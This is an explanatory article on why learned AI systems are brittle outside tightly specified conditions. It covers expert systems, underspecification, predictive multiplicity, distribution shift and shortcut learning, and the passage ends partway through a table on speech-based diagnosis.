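# Brittleness of Learned AI Systems Outside Tightly Specified Tasks

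## What does it mean to call a learned system brittle?

Machine learning produces computer programs by fitting them to examples of a task, instead of having someone write out the rules. These programs, called learned systems, now transcribe speech, read medical scans, forecast demand and answer questions in ordinary English. Critics have long complained that they are brittle, meaning that they do well on the task their builders had in mind but fail badly, in ways nobody predicted, when circumstances change slightly. Critics usually explain this by saying that such systems are dependable only when someone has precisely specified the task, the measure of success and the operating conditions beforehand.

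### Fitting a program to data

For example, a controller for a kitchen light might check every minute whether a motion sensor has fired, how bright the room is, and what time it is, then output "on" or "off". A programmer could write the rule by hand. To have the controller learn it instead, the builder records these readings for a few months, along with the position of the light switch, which the people in the house work themselves. The builder then looks for a program that reproduces the switch position from the readings.

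That program is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. With arbitrary starting values its outputs are bad, and the builder can measure how bad:

error = (minutes in which the output differs from the switch) ÷ (all recorded minutes)

Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error until it stops falling. The title of the textbook chapter *Machine learning as minimization of errors* summarizes the idea. In practice, builders use a smoother measure than a raw count of errors, because a tiny adjustment often leaves the count unchanged. Nothing in the procedure refers to kitchens or to why people want light in them.

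A low error on the recorded minutes proves little, since a formula with enough parameters can reproduce them without having captured any pattern. So the builder runs a held-out test, setting some data aside before training, say every fifth day, and measuring the error on those days alone. Suppose the controller matches the switch on 97% of 1,000 independent held-out occasions. The standard error is then √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 1,000), about half a percentage point, and the builder can be fairly confident that the true figure lies between 96% and 98%. People who complain about brittleness sometimes understate the value of this evidence, but it applies only to further occasions from the same source.

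That source is usually called the training distribution, meaning the range of situations the data came from and how often each occurred. For the kitchen, it might cover October to January, two adults with office jobs, and a working sensor. It contains many dark weekday evenings but no crawling babies. The held-out days have no babies either, because they come from the same months and the same two adults. Frequency also matters. If someone walks in at three in the morning on one occasion in 200, a controller that gets this wrong every time loses half a percentage point of accuracy.

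### Three meanings of "specified"

People who call a task "well specified" may mean any of three things, and arguments about brittleness tend to slide between them.

People who call a task tightly specified may mean that someone has written rules for the behaviour. For a kitchen light, the rules might be to switch on if there is motion and the room is dark, and to switch off after ten minutes without motion. The learned part of a system has no such rules, almost by definition. Or they may mean that there is a stated measure of success. Every learned system has some such measure, because training needs an error to reduce, but it can poorly reflect what people want. Suppose a learned controller for the kitchen light is scored on how closely it matches the occupants' use of the switch. If they often forget to turn the light off at bedtime, a controller that leaves it on all night will score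 well.

The remaining meaning is stated operating conditions, which are the rooms, sensors, occupants and seasons the builder vouches for. Training can run without anyone writing these down, but in the rest of engineering, brittleness is defined in terms of them. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) describes brittleness as a sudden, steep fall in performance once an input passes its specified tolerance or the surroundings pass specified operating boundaries. The paper borrows its terms from materials science: "hardness" is performance within tolerance, "ductility" is performance outside it, and brittleness is hardness divided by ductility. On that definition, a system can become more brittle just by getting better at its normal job. The paper's examples come from communications networks, where an application may run well until bandwidth drops below a certain point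 and then degrade rapidly. This definition requires someone to have specified the boundaries, and nobody has done so for the kitchen light.

A task can be narrow without being tightly specified. A narrow system does one job, while a general model, such as the language model behind a chat assistant, does many. Narrowness seems to help. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) attributed the success of many programs of their day to a narrow focus, and Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, found AI's greatest successes in narrow domains such as the board game Go, face recognition and the diagnosis of infectious disease. But these domains differ in how tightly they are specified. A Go program deals only with a board and stones, and the rules define every legal move. Face recognition is just as narrow, but the system must handle faces at any angle and in any light. The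 kitchen controller, with one bit of output, is about as narrow as a program can be, yet it must work in whatever conditions arise in the kitchen.

### A definition

Cummings (2021) writes in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (AI Magazine) that brittleness occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions", a definition that covers most uses of the word. Her first example is speech software that handles a speaker from New York City but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia or someone with a foreign accent, which is a nuisance on a telephone menu. Her other examples come from the driverless cars of the time, whose vision software struggled when snow covered part of a lane marking or a branch hid part of a traffic sign. A human driver fills in the missing part from experience,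 usually without noticing.

People who call a system brittle normally mean that its performance drops steeply and unexpectedly, two features that Cummings's wording leaves out. Bush and his co-authors put steepness at the centre. A light controller that slips from 97% to 94% when the clocks change has got only slightly worse, so "brittle" would be a strange word for it. The word also doesn't fit a light that fails in a power cut, because that failure is easy to foresee. Brittleness is therefore a sharp, hard-to-foresee loss of performance when a system meets conditions outside those it was built or tested for. It is a matter of degree, and it is relative to some set of conditions.

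### From written rules to learned ones

Cummings's definition applies to any algorithm, learned or not. In the 1980s, critics called expert systems brittle. These programs did no learning and instead stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules of the form "if the facts match this pattern, take this action."

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had contemplated and usually gave no sign when they reached their limits. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Used as intended, MYCIN outscored medical students, interns and practising physicians, and matched specialists. If told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, however, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing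 more. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none that took account of death.

When given a bacterium missing from its list, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but safe. Cholera was on the list, so the program treated the case as routine, which was dangerous.

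Two rival remedies soon emerged. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's remarks and proposed to supply the missing common sense by hand. Their project, Cyc, would spend a decade building an enormous store of everyday facts, such as that an object can't be in two places at once, for a program to use when its specialist rules didn't cover a case. They were sceptical of the alternative, machine learning, because decades of work had convinced them that it would not scale up without such a base of knowledge to start from.

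John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took the opposite approach to expert systems and wrote a 1986 chapter titled "Escaping Brittleness". The economist Kenneth Arrow, reviewing Holland's work in *Much coming from little*, wrote that expert systems are built by questioning experts and codifying their answers, while Holland exposed the system to experience and let it learn.

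Holland's programs still consisted of if-then rules, but nobody wrote them. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, describes the machinery, and it fits the kitchen light well. Code each moment as three digits: motion or not, after midnight or not, dark or not. A rule's condition is a string such as 1#1, where # matches either digit, so this rule covers motion in a dark room at any hour. Its action might be "on". Another rule, 111, covers only motion in the dark after midnight, and its action might be "off", because at that hour it is generally the cat. When several rules match, each makes a bid:

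bid = β × specificity × strength

Here β is a constant between 0 and 1, specificity is the share of the condition that is not #, and strength is a running credit that grows when the rule contributes to a reward. The program picks a winner at random, with chances in proportion to the bids. When the two rules have equal strength, the general rule bids ⅔ as much as the cat rule, so the cat rule wins three times in five, and more often as it earns credit. Occasionally, a procedure modelled on natural selection combines parts of strong rules to make new ones and discards weak ones.

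Such a program was attractive because it could adapt to something new without losing what it already did well. New rules would take over only in situations that the established ones handled badly. Forrest and Mitchell (2016), in *Adaptive Computation*, quote Holland calling this competition between rules "a graceful way of handling perpetual novelty". *Induction*, the book he and his co-authors published in 1986, more bluntly promised performance and learning "without the 'brittleness' characteristic of most expert systems". Bull and Kovacs quote the passage at the start of their introduction to *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*.

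According to Bull, the full design was complicated, and researchers struggled to get the intended behaviour out of it even after many modifications. Interest waned until 1995, when Stewart Wilson introduced a version that judged each rule by how accurately it predicted its reward. The hope that learning would cure brittleness outlasted the original design. Middlesex University's *AI and Brittlenss* [sic], a lecture slide apparently from 2009, still calls learning "certainly part of the solution", though it adds that machine learning at the time mostly ran on preprocessed or simplified data.

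When learning became the dominant method, critics made the same charge against it. Brachman and Levesque call brittleness a well-known shortcoming of 1980s expert systems that applies equally to systems trained on large amounts of data. Cummings thinks both kinds are brittle and doubts that combining them would help. These criticisms do not vindicate hand-written rules. *AI is brittle*, a December 2019 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, makes the complaint against learned systems plainly, and remarks in passing that rule-based approaches generally never succeeded.

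### The argument, taken apart

The modern form of the charge runs together four claims that can stand or fall separately:

1. A good test score does not fix how a system behaves elsewhere.
2. Real settings differ from the training data.
3. The resulting failures cannot be foreseen.
4. Tighter specification would prevent them.

The first is a point about what tests can establish. Imagine two kitchen controllers, one relying on motion and the other on the clock. In a household with regular habits they might agree on every held-out minute, then part company the first time somebody takes a day off. (The technical term for a training procedure that leaves this open is underspecification.)

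The second is about the world, and such a difference is called distribution shift. The Language Log post reports that engineers at Google trained a speech recogniser on 60,000 hours of spoken search queries. Its word error rate was 4.9% on test data of the same kind, 17.5% on telephone speech, 49.0% on a set of audiobook recordings, and 69.1% on YouTube. When the engineers trained on all their sources together, 288,000 hours of speech, the results improved, but the error rate on call-centre recordings was still about 35%. MITRE's *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, a web page from an American non-profit research organisation, states the general principle that a system's success is specific to a task and depends on the data it receives and the environment it works in.

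Claim 3 is much stronger than the first two and doesn't follow from them, because a failure can have a predictable cause, such as snow. The critics have in mind something more like another of MITRE's cases, in which a phone's owner fitted a three-dollar screen protector and found that anyone's fingerprint would then unlock it. Language Log calls results on unfamiliar material "unpredictably poor", which might mean that nobody can predict where a system will fail, or only that nobody can predict how badly.

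People who accept the other three claims disagree about claim 4. Many engineers would rather collect enough additional examples to bring the snow and the branches inside the training distribution. Cummings calls this finger-in-the-dyke engineering, since every new sensor or condition requires another round of data. She wants developers to show that a system works in its intended operational domain before they release it, and she sees a place for imperfect systems, such as slow driverless shuttles, in protected settings. Brachman and Levesque want research on common sense. Lenat and colleagues had already objected in 1985 that working from a detailed "spec" was of little use in AI, because the field takes on ill-structured problems.

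Claim 4 also depends on what kind of specification it refers to. MYCIN had written rules for everything it did, yet it was the original example of a brittle program. For claim 4 to be defensible, "specification" has to mean a stated measure of success, stated operating conditions, or rules that do something MYCIN's did not.

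## Why can two systems with the same test score behave differently in use?

When the motion-based and clock-based kitchen controllers have the same test score, the builder has no reason to prefer either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that such ties are common in modern machine learning and are a key reason systems misbehave after launch.

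Their account starts with the function class, F, which is the set of all programs that a training procedure could return. Coding the kitchen in three digits, as for Holland's rules (motion, after midnight, dark), gives eight possible situations. A program assigns "on" or "off" to each one, so F contains 2⁸ = 256 programs. The predictive risk of a program f is the average error it would make on the training distribution:

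risk(f) = average of loss(f(x), y)

Here x stands for the readings and y for the right answer. The loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one, and the held-out test estimates the average loss.

Suppose everyone in the house goes to bed at eleven and uses the switch consistently. The two situations with motion after midnight never occur in the data, so a program can output "on" or "off" for either one without affecting its score. Four programs therefore tie with a risk of zero. D'Amour and colleagues use F* for the set of programs at or near the lowest risk. Training returns one member of F*, and the score does not determine which.

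In a neural network with millions of parameters, F* is far too large to list, and accidents of training, such as the order of the examples and the random starting values of the parameters, determine which member of F* the builder gets. Both depend on a random seed, a number the builder usually picks without thought. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements builders have in mind and those their procedure enforces. The kitchen's builder presumably wanted light for a parent who gets up at three with a sick child, but the training procedure enforced only agreement with the switch.

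### An epidemic with two possible peaks

Underspecification doesn't require a large network. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate it with a textbook model of an epidemic that has two adjustable numbers. Let S be the share of the population still susceptible and I the share currently infected. Each day, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and recover at a rate γ:

change in S = −βSI

change in I = βSI − γI

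Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to (β − γ)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − γ. We can therefore estimate β − γ from case counts in this period, but we can learn almost nothing from them about β or γ separately.

The later course depends on their ratio, R = β/γ. Infections peak when new cases and recoveries balance, which happens when S = 1/R. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives I = 1 − S + (ln S)/R, and putting in S = 1/R gives the share infected at the peak:

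peak = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

Two pairs of values show how much this matters.

| | Slow recovery | Fast recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate β | 0.2 a day | 0.6 a day |
| Recovery rate γ | 0.1 a day | 0.5 a day |
| Average length of infection | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth rate, β − γ | 0.1 a day | 0.1 a day |
| R | 2 | 1.2 |
| Share infected at the peak | 15.3% | 1.5% |

In a city of a million people with ten initial cases, both versions predict roughly 160 infected people after four weeks. One then predicts that about 153,000 people will be ill at once, and the other predicts about 15,000. The difference would matter a great deal to a hospital planner, but four weeks of case counts would hardly help the planner choose between the two versions.

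When D'Amour and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to early case counts, its forecast depended on the starting values used in training. An analyst who ran the procedure once would get a single curve that fit the data very well, with no sign that other starting values gave different forecasts. Doctors could choose between the forecasts by measuring how long patients stay infectious, but the case counts don't contain that information.

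### Retraining with a different seed

Some failures would happen whichever program in F* the builder got. If the occupants are forgetful, for instance, every program that matches the switch closely will leave the light on all night. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, because a good score conflicts with good behaviour. Shortcuts, which are cues that work only in the training data, can also cause structural failures. In an underspecified failure, a good score is compatible with good behaviour, but only some programs in F* behave well, and the seed determines whether the builder gets one of them.

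This suggests an experiment. Train the same system many times, change only the seed, and compare the results under conditions that matter in use. If every copy fails in the same way, the problem is structural. If the copies have equal test scores but scatter under the new conditions, the procedure is underspecified. The comparison needs a stress test, meaning a test of one required behaviour under changed conditions, and D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three types:

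- A stratified test divides the test data into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and scores each group separately.
- A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as blurred photographs.
- A contrastive test alters one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. The tester might swap "he" for "she" in a sentence about a doctor.

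D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On severely pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, 24 times as large. They report a similar pattern in a larger network first trained on 300 million images.

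Underspecification explains the differences between copies in this experiment, but not most of the fall in accuracy. Pixelation lowered accuracy by an average of 56 points, and the typical copy differed from that average by only two or three. All fifty copies shared most of the loss, so a different random seed would not have prevented most of it.

In medicine, variation between networks can matter even when their average performance holds up. The team trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera that was absent from training. On these images, performance varied more between random seeds than would be expected from the ordinary test. Networks that recognised skin conditions had stable overall accuracy across seeds, but their accuracy for patients with particular skin types varied. A hospital that bought one of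 these networks based on its overall score could not tell from that score how well it would work with a new type of camera or for patients with a particular skin type.

Another case study used health records to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. These records reflect hospital routine as well as physiology, since doctors tend to order certain blood tests at certain hours. A program can therefore predict well by relying on physiology, on hospital routine, or on both. The team changed the time of day and the selection of laboratory results in the records, which should make little difference to a prediction based on physiology. Some predictions flipped, and the number that flipped depended on the seed.

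In a more recent and starker example, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model to 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, using six seeds. Every run started from the same parameters, so the seed could affect little besides the order of the data and which connections were randomly switched off during training. On held-out audiobooks, the six word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they spanned 8.57 points. The seed with the best audiobook score had the worst score on Common Voice, so a builder who kept the top scorer, as is usual, would have chosen the worst of the six models for the volunteers' speech.

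### Equal error on the same data

The differences in those experiments emerged when the data changed, but Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) found differences on the held-out data itself in *Same Error, Different Function*. They trained neural networks to forecast the next day's volatility, or size of price swings, for S&P 500 shares. They combined four network designs with three optimisers, which are procedures for adjusting the parameters during training, and ran each combination with thirteen seeds. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference in average error.

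To separate the optimiser's effect from luck, they also trained pairs of networks with different optimisers, from the same starting parameters and on the same data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, changing the optimiser moved the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than rerunning either optimiser with new seeds. The two networks' forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Some networks put more weight on the last few days of prices and others on a longer history.

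A gap of 5% to 17% of the typical error is modest and would not matter for many purposes, but it did when the researchers used the forecasts to rank shares and build portfolios. Before trading costs, the portfolios earned similar returns for the risk taken, but the amount of buying and selling they required differed by up to 58%, so some would cost an investor more to run than others. A simple linear formula based on average volatility over the past week, month and quarter had the lowest error of all, so it is unclear what the networks added.

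### Different decisions about the same person

The statistician Leo Breiman described this problem in 2001, well before D'Amour and colleagues named it. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. A Rashomon set contains every model in a function class whose error is within some margin ε of the best model's, so it is much the same as F*. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when models in the set give different answers about the same case.

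Two models that are each wrong on 3% of cases can disagree on anywhere from none to 6% of cases, depending on how much their errors overlap. If each is wrong on 30%, they can disagree on up to 60%. Error rates in lending and the courts are closer to 30% than to 3%. A rejected loan applicant can therefore fairly ask why the lender didn't use an equally accurate model that would have approved the application. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes a term for this problem, a "crisis of justifiability".

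Real models may not come close to those limits. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied the prediction of reoffending in Catalonia, where prisons have used a statistical risk tool since 2009. From records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with nearly equal error and similar error rates across demographic groups. They also derived a formula for the lowest possible agreement among such models. By that formula, 78 models that were each wrong about 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of such models on their test data, could agree on as few as 54% of predictions on average.

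The actual figure was 91%, even though the models weighted the prisoners' characteristics very differently. All 78 models gave the same answer for nearly 70% of the 1,881 people in the test group, and most of the disagreement concerned people close to the line between high and low risk. Singh and Castillo suggest that the agreement may be partly due to the extra conditions they imposed, such as a rule that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a person's score. Earlier studies without such conditions often found much more disagreement. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because with error rates like these, many of the unanimous predictions must have been wrong.

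People may not act on disagreements between models. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this during a real admissions season at a selective American university. They built two models by the same method, one from a single year of past applications and the other from two years. The models had similar accuracy but put 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. In 45% of those cases, the models differed by only one tenth. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers would see.

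Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected. The result is reassuring but not decisive. The margin of error allows an effect of about one percentage point, which would be a quarter of an applicant's chances, since only about 4% of these applicants got in. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters and had the final say, so the finding is little reassurance about systems that decide automatically.

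Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. A provider could do this by retraining the system several times and measuring how often the versions' predictions differ for each person. Users would then know which cases to treat with caution. This method requires few resources and works for any kind of model, but it identifies only the cases on which the retrained versions differ.

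### Averaging models and adding data

If training returns an arbitrary member of F*, it helps to train many models, together called an ensemble, and average their answers. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) used ensembles to decide which predictions to send to a human expert. Compared with checking a single model, the ensembles let far fewer errors through unreviewed but moderately increased the experts' workload.

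But averaging mainly makes the answer stable, and a stable answer may still be wrong. Averaging the two epidemic forecasts gives a peak of at most 8.4%, which is far from the truth whichever disease the city has. D'Amour and colleagues do not regard averaging as a guaranteed fix. Banerjee and colleagues point out that small ensembles can still disagree with one another, and that models can agree and all be wrong. Averaging does not remove structural failures, because every model in the ensemble shares them.

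Averaging is not always the best way to settle a disagreement between models. Singh and Castillo got higher balanced accuracy, which counts errors on reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally, by giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models produced. An average would have concealed this choice about which errors to tolerate, which they defend on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. But the policy missed 31% of those who reoffended, compared with 17% for their ordinary scoring models.

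More training data may reduce the differences between systems trained from different random seeds, if it is the right kind of data. When Ginjala and colleagues repeated their experiment with 960 hours of speech, adding harder recordings to the clear ones, the differences between seeds shrank on most measures but did not disappear. With clear speech alone, however, results varied more between seeds after training on 460 hours than on 100. Variety may have mattered more than volume, but the experiment was too small to separate the two.

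In the kitchen example, more data alone may not distinguish the four programs. They would still be tied after another thousand evenings with a household that goes to bed at eleven, but a single walk to the fridge at three in the morning would eliminate two of them. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no amount of data from a source can settle what a program should do in situations the source never produces.

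An experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink tracks the size of the number, illustrates the theorem. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited individual digits so that shape and colour no longer matched, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based ones 26% of the time. A procedure that chose informative edits could establish what a network was responding to with about fourteen edits per picture. Its guarantee holds only if the true explanation is among the candidates the researchers listed beforehand. When it wasn't, the procedure could issue a void guarantee, and twenty random checks caught only 69% of these.

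Someone therefore has to think of the missing situation before anyone can collect data on it or test for it. D'Amour and Heller recommend that builders state their requirements beyond accuracy and write a stress test for each one. This recommendation supports a modest version of the claim that tighter specification prevents failures, because a builder who has written down "works at three in the morning" can reject the programs that don't. D'Amour and Heller expect the list to need continual revision because the requirements and the world keep changing.

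## Why does accuracy fall when conditions change?

The fifty image-recognition networks all lost most of their accuracy because the photographs had changed. How much accuracy a system loses depends on what changed and which cues it was using.

### Three kinds of shift

Let p(x) be how often the readings x occur, p(y) how often y is the right answer, and p(y | x) how often y is right when the readings are x. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of distribution shift, which Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, sets out formally:

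- In covariate shift, the inputs p(x) change but p(y | x) does not. A kitchen controller trained from October to January meets its first June evening. People still want light in a dark room, but the brightness readings at dinner time are ones the controller has rarely seen.
- In prior probability shift, some outcomes become more or less common, so p(y) changes, but each outcome still produces the same readings as before. An alarm that detects leaks from the sound of the pipes moves from old houses to new flats, where leaks are rarer but sound the same.
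- In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. A couple puts a cot in their open-plan kitchen. Motion in the dark at nine in the evening used to mean that someone wanted light, and now the light would wake the baby.

Covariate shift can lower accuracy because real programs approximate the right answer only for readings like those that were plentiful in their training data. A program that had learned the right answer for every possible reading would be unaffected. On a June evening, the controller is extrapolating beyond its training data.

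Prior probability shift, a change in how common each outcome is, can make a system much less useful without changing its accuracy. Suppose a leak alarm has 90% sensitivity (it goes off for 90% of real leaks) and 90% specificity (it stays quiet for 90% of harmless noises). In old houses, where 20% of unusual pipe noises are leaks, about 69% of its alarms are real. In new flats, where only 2% are leaks, about 16% of its alarms are real, although it still classifies 90% of noises correctly.

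| Per 1,000 unusual noises | Old houses | New flats |
|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 200 | 20 |
| Alerts for real leaks | 180 | 18 |
| Alerts for harmless noises | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 69% | 16% |

The alarm classifies 90% of noises correctly in both buildings. But residents of the flats get more than five false alerts for every real one, and many will presumably unplug it. An alarm that never went off would be right 98% of the time there. An installer who knows the new leak rate can compensate by raising the alarm's threshold for evidence, which makes this the easiest kind of shift to repair. Groh's formula for prior probability shift mistakenly holds p(y | x) fixed. The same alert means a leak 69% of the time in one building and 16% in the other, so the fixed quantity must be p(x | y), the sound that a leak makes.

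Groh thinks that most real shifts mix all three kinds, and that the categories describe symptoms whose causes lie in how people create, collect and select data. These causes can be hard to spot. He cites researchers who built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another standard photograph collection, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 3% to 15%, apparently because the new sets differed from the originals in subtle, unintended ways.

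### A shortcut in the kitchen

Small changes can do a lot of damage when a system relies on the wrong cue. Suppose the builder of the kitchen controller adds a reading for whether the radio is on. People want light in half of the recorded minutes. The motion sensor agrees with "light wanted" 85% of the time. The radio agrees 95% of the time, because the cook likes to listen to it while making dinner. Suppose also that the two cues make their errors independently, given the right answer. They then disagree in two ways:

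radio right, motion wrong: 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of minutes

radio wrong, motion right: 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25% of minutes

The program's choice of cue matters only when the two cues disagree, and in those cases the radio is right more than three times as often as the motion sensor. The best possible program for this training distribution therefore relies only on the radio, and it scores 95% on the held-out test.

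Then the family starts leaving the radio on around the clock. They want light only half the time, so the radio no longer predicts when they want it, and the controller's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%. A program that used only motion would still be 85% accurate.

The controller had learned a shortcut, a cue that worked only in the training data. More data from the same months would not have fixed this, because the radio came out ten percentage points ahead on the held-out test and would have come out ahead on the added data too.

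*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a standard formal definition, which splits the readings into core and spurious features. A feature is core if its relation to the right answer y, written p(feature | y), is the same in training and in use, and spurious if that relation changes. Motion is a core feature here and the radio is a spurious one, but only because of what the family did later. If the motion sensor had broken instead, motion would be spurious and the radio core, so you can't tell from the training data which cue will last.

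Training also tends to favour shortcuts for reasons other than accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a "simplicity bias" whereby neural networks tend to learn cues that are easy to fit, such as a background texture, and neglect more complicated ones that also predict the answer, such as an animal's shape. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows mathematically that simple classifiers can come to rely on a spurious feature even in tasks so easy that one would expect them to manage without it. This happens because the spurious correlation skews the geometry and statistics of the training data.

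If the radio's reliability varies from house to house and the motion sensor's does not, a builder with data from several households can also train the system to prefer stable cues. This is the idea behind invariant risk minimisation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested the method on text classifiers, using three datasets and three ways of creating a shortcut. When the researchers reversed the shortcut, so that it pointed to the wrong answer, the method beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On familiar data it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points. Similarly, the motion-only rule in the kitchen loses 10 points in the old conditions and gains 35 in the new ones. However, the researchers planted the study's shortcuts themselves. According to Delzer and Bender, independent comparisons of such remedies have had mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes doing as well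 or better.

### Cows, stars and chest X-rays

The best-known account of the problem is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). It describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were moved, because it had learned locations. A person would have gone by shape, and counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the right answers on held-out pictures that keep the original arrangement. The paper notes that a convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut, because its design makes it largely insensitive to where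 an object appears.

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Another network labelled an empty green hillside as "a herd of grazing sheep". Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. Delzer and Bender mention an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

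An influential case comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They scored neural networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

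They trained one network on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, and tested it in four ways:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, mixed | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, absent from training | 0.815 |

The score is far higher on the mixed images than on images from either hospital alone. Much of it must therefore come from telling the hospitals apart, which helps because pneumonia is much more common at one of them. A program that ranked images only by hospital scored 0.861 on the mixed set. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each hospital.

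They then tested this explanation by drawing training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times as much pneumonia as the other, the network's score on the training hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

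Recognizing the hospital inflated the network's test score considerably but did not account for all of it. The network still reached an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, where knowing the hospital is no help, so it had learned something that carried over to new patients. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that it managed its predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all". The size of the loss is also uncertain, since only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital did worse at each other's hospital, but not significantly worse in Indiana than at their own.

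A system can lose accuracy even within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on its first dataset, which ran to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second dataset, which came from the same institution and ran to January 2022.

### Diagnosis from silence

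More recently, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) tested in *All I Hear is Noise?* whether programs that diagnose illness from speech respond to the voice. They removed the speech from five widely used collections of clinical recordings, joined the remaining silences, and trained classifiers on those. They compared the results with those of classifiers trained on the full recordings. No speaker appeared in both training and test data.

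The researchers converted the sound into numbers in three ways, so there are three comparisons for each collection. The table shows the range of F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1.

| Collection | What the classifier predicted | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 15 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 |
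| DAIC-WoZ | Depression | 275 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 128 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |

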